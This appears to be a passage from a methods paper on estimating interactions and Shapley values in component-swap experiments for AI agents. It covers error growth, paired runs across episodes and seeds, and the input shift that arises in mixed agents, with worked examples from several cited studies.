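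| Repaired | Change in Sharpe ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Average returns | +0.020 ± 0.206 |
| Scenarios | +0.079 ± 0.066 |
| Average returns and scenarios | +0.221 ± 0.160 |
| All three | +0.218 ± 0.164 |

The joint repair helped, and it gained 0.122 more than the sum of the gains from each repair alone. Alzahrani estimates that this interaction makes up 55% of the total gain, but its margin of error is ±0.18, so the interval includes zero. The experiment supports making both repairs but doesn't establish that either makes the other more effective.

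An interaction is less certain than the scores it comes from because it combines the errors of all of them. Suppose each combination runs for $n$ independent episodes and succeeds with probability $p$. The standard error of one success rate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 episodes and $p = 0.5$, this is 5 points. A two-way interaction adds and subtracts four success rates. Their variances add regardless of sign, so the interaction's standard error is $\sqrt{4\sigma^2} = 2\sigma$, or 10 points, and its 95% interval is about ±20 points. Each further component doubles the number of success rates involved. The last column gives the total for all the combinations needed to estimate that quantity.

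| Quantity | Standard error with 100 episodes per combination | Total episodes for a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate | 5 points | 100 |
| Effect of one swap | 7 points | 400 |
| Two-way interaction | 10 points | 1,600 |
| Three-way interaction | 14 points | 6,400 |
| Four-way interaction | 20 points | 25,600 |

Shapley values have much smaller errors than interactions because they average over many combinations. With 100 episodes per combination, the standard error of a Shapley value is 5 points for two components and about 3 for four. A factorial can therefore give a fairly precise Shapley value even when the individual interactions are too noisy to interpret. In *CO-GRAFT*, for instance, repeating the same run could change a score by about a point. If that is the standard deviation for each combination, a four-role interaction has a standard error of 4 points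 from run-to-run variation alone. Every four-role interaction in the study is about that size or smaller.

The interactions in Section 5 have the same weakness. If we treat the runs as independent, the 11-point interaction on the farthest Two-Room goals has a standard error of about 6 points, and the 17-point interaction on Cube has a standard error of about 9. None of the nine interactions is clearly different from zero on its own. But their average is 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, which is good evidence that exact dynamics and the graph cost generally helped each other.

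### Pairing the runs

Runs don't have to be independent. If every combination faces the same starting states, goals and random seeds, a researcher can calculate the interaction separately for each episode and then average. For episode $i$, let $Y_i(S)$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. With components $a$ and $b$,

$$d_i = Y_i(ab) - Y_i(a) - Y_i(b) + Y_i(\varnothing)$$

If every combination succeeds in an episode, or every combination fails, then $d_i = 0$. Chance differences in how many easy episodes each combination gets therefore no longer add noise. Suppose $d_i$ is 0 in 80 of 100 episodes, 1 in 15 and −1 in 5. The interaction is then 10 points with a standard error of 4.4, less than half the error for independent runs at 50% success.

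Pairing helps only if researchers keep the results of individual episodes. Alzahrani used the same simulated markets for every combination but saved only summaries for some combinations. Clean average returns appear to add 0.142 once the scenarios are clean, but we can't put an interval on that figure because the episode results are lost. You et al. kept the outcome for each start–goal pair, so resampling whole pairs, with all four outcomes kept together, would give proper intervals for the interactions in their study.

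When there are too many components to test every combination, researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) did this for a robot policy to find out which inputs mattered at each stage of a task. They treated each input at each stage, such as the wrist camera during the grasp, as a separate component. For each sampled order, they started with every input replaced by an uninformative average, then restored the inputs one at a time and reran the robot after each change.

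They sampled 128 orders per task. With 12 components, that would take 1,664 runs, whereas a full factorial would require running each of 4,096 combinations many times. All the runs in one order shared a random seed, so each input's effect came from a paired comparison. Restoring an input can at most turn a failure into a success or the reverse, so the standard error of a Shapley value from 128 orders is at most about 9 percentage points.

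Pairing runs by random seed becomes less effective as the runs diverge. Once the robot takes a different path, the same random numbers apply to different events, and the two runs may have little in common.

### Unfamiliar inputs in the mixed agents

Running every combination doesn't stop a swap from changing the other components' inputs. In Section 2's example of a plan worth 10, the plan's score in the four combinations is:

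| | Learned value function | Exact value function |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | 8 | 7 |
| Exact dynamics | 16 | 10 |

The interaction is $10 - 16 - 7 + 8 = -5$. If the value function had overrated the true end state by 1, as it did the predicted one, the score with exact dynamics would have been 11 and the interaction would have been zero. The whole interaction therefore comes from substitution-induced shift. But plans P and Q, also from Section 2, produced an interaction with no shift, because the agent acts on a comparison between plans. Both kinds appear as a single number in a factorial table.

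The same doubt applies to *CO-GRAFT*. In the mixed agents, each model continues text that a different model wrote, and it may handle that text badly. Adding trained reasoning alone raised the Llama agent's score by only 0.1 points. The untrained model may have been unable to use that reasoning, or the unfamiliar text may have degraded its output. Chandradevan and colleagues checked their software against the original code, and 28 of 32 scores agreed to within a point. But they could only check agents in which one model wrote everything, where this problem doesn't arise.

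Kim and Park deliberately include such changes. Replacing an early input makes the robot move differently, so its cameras later record different scenes, and the early input's Shapley value includes those effects. Kim and Park report that some later inputs became about 3.3 times as valuable when an early input was missing. Some of that increase comes from how they selected the pairs. They calculated it for pairs with a negative interaction, which means that one input is worth more when the other is absent.

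A researcher can partly separate shift from other interactions by treating the training of the remaining parts as a component too. Section 8's example gives a success rate for each pairing of learned or exact dynamics with the old or retrained value function. The interaction is $80 - 52 - 50 + 60 = 38$ points, a strong sign that each value function works better with the dynamics it was trained with. The Shapley values, 11 points for exact dynamics and 9 for the retrained value function, don't show this mismatch.

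Retraining the remaining parts for every combination is more thorough, but with four components and five random seeds it would take 80 training runs. Logging the inputs that reach each component takes far less computation, and it can show which mixed agents were working on states they had never trained on.
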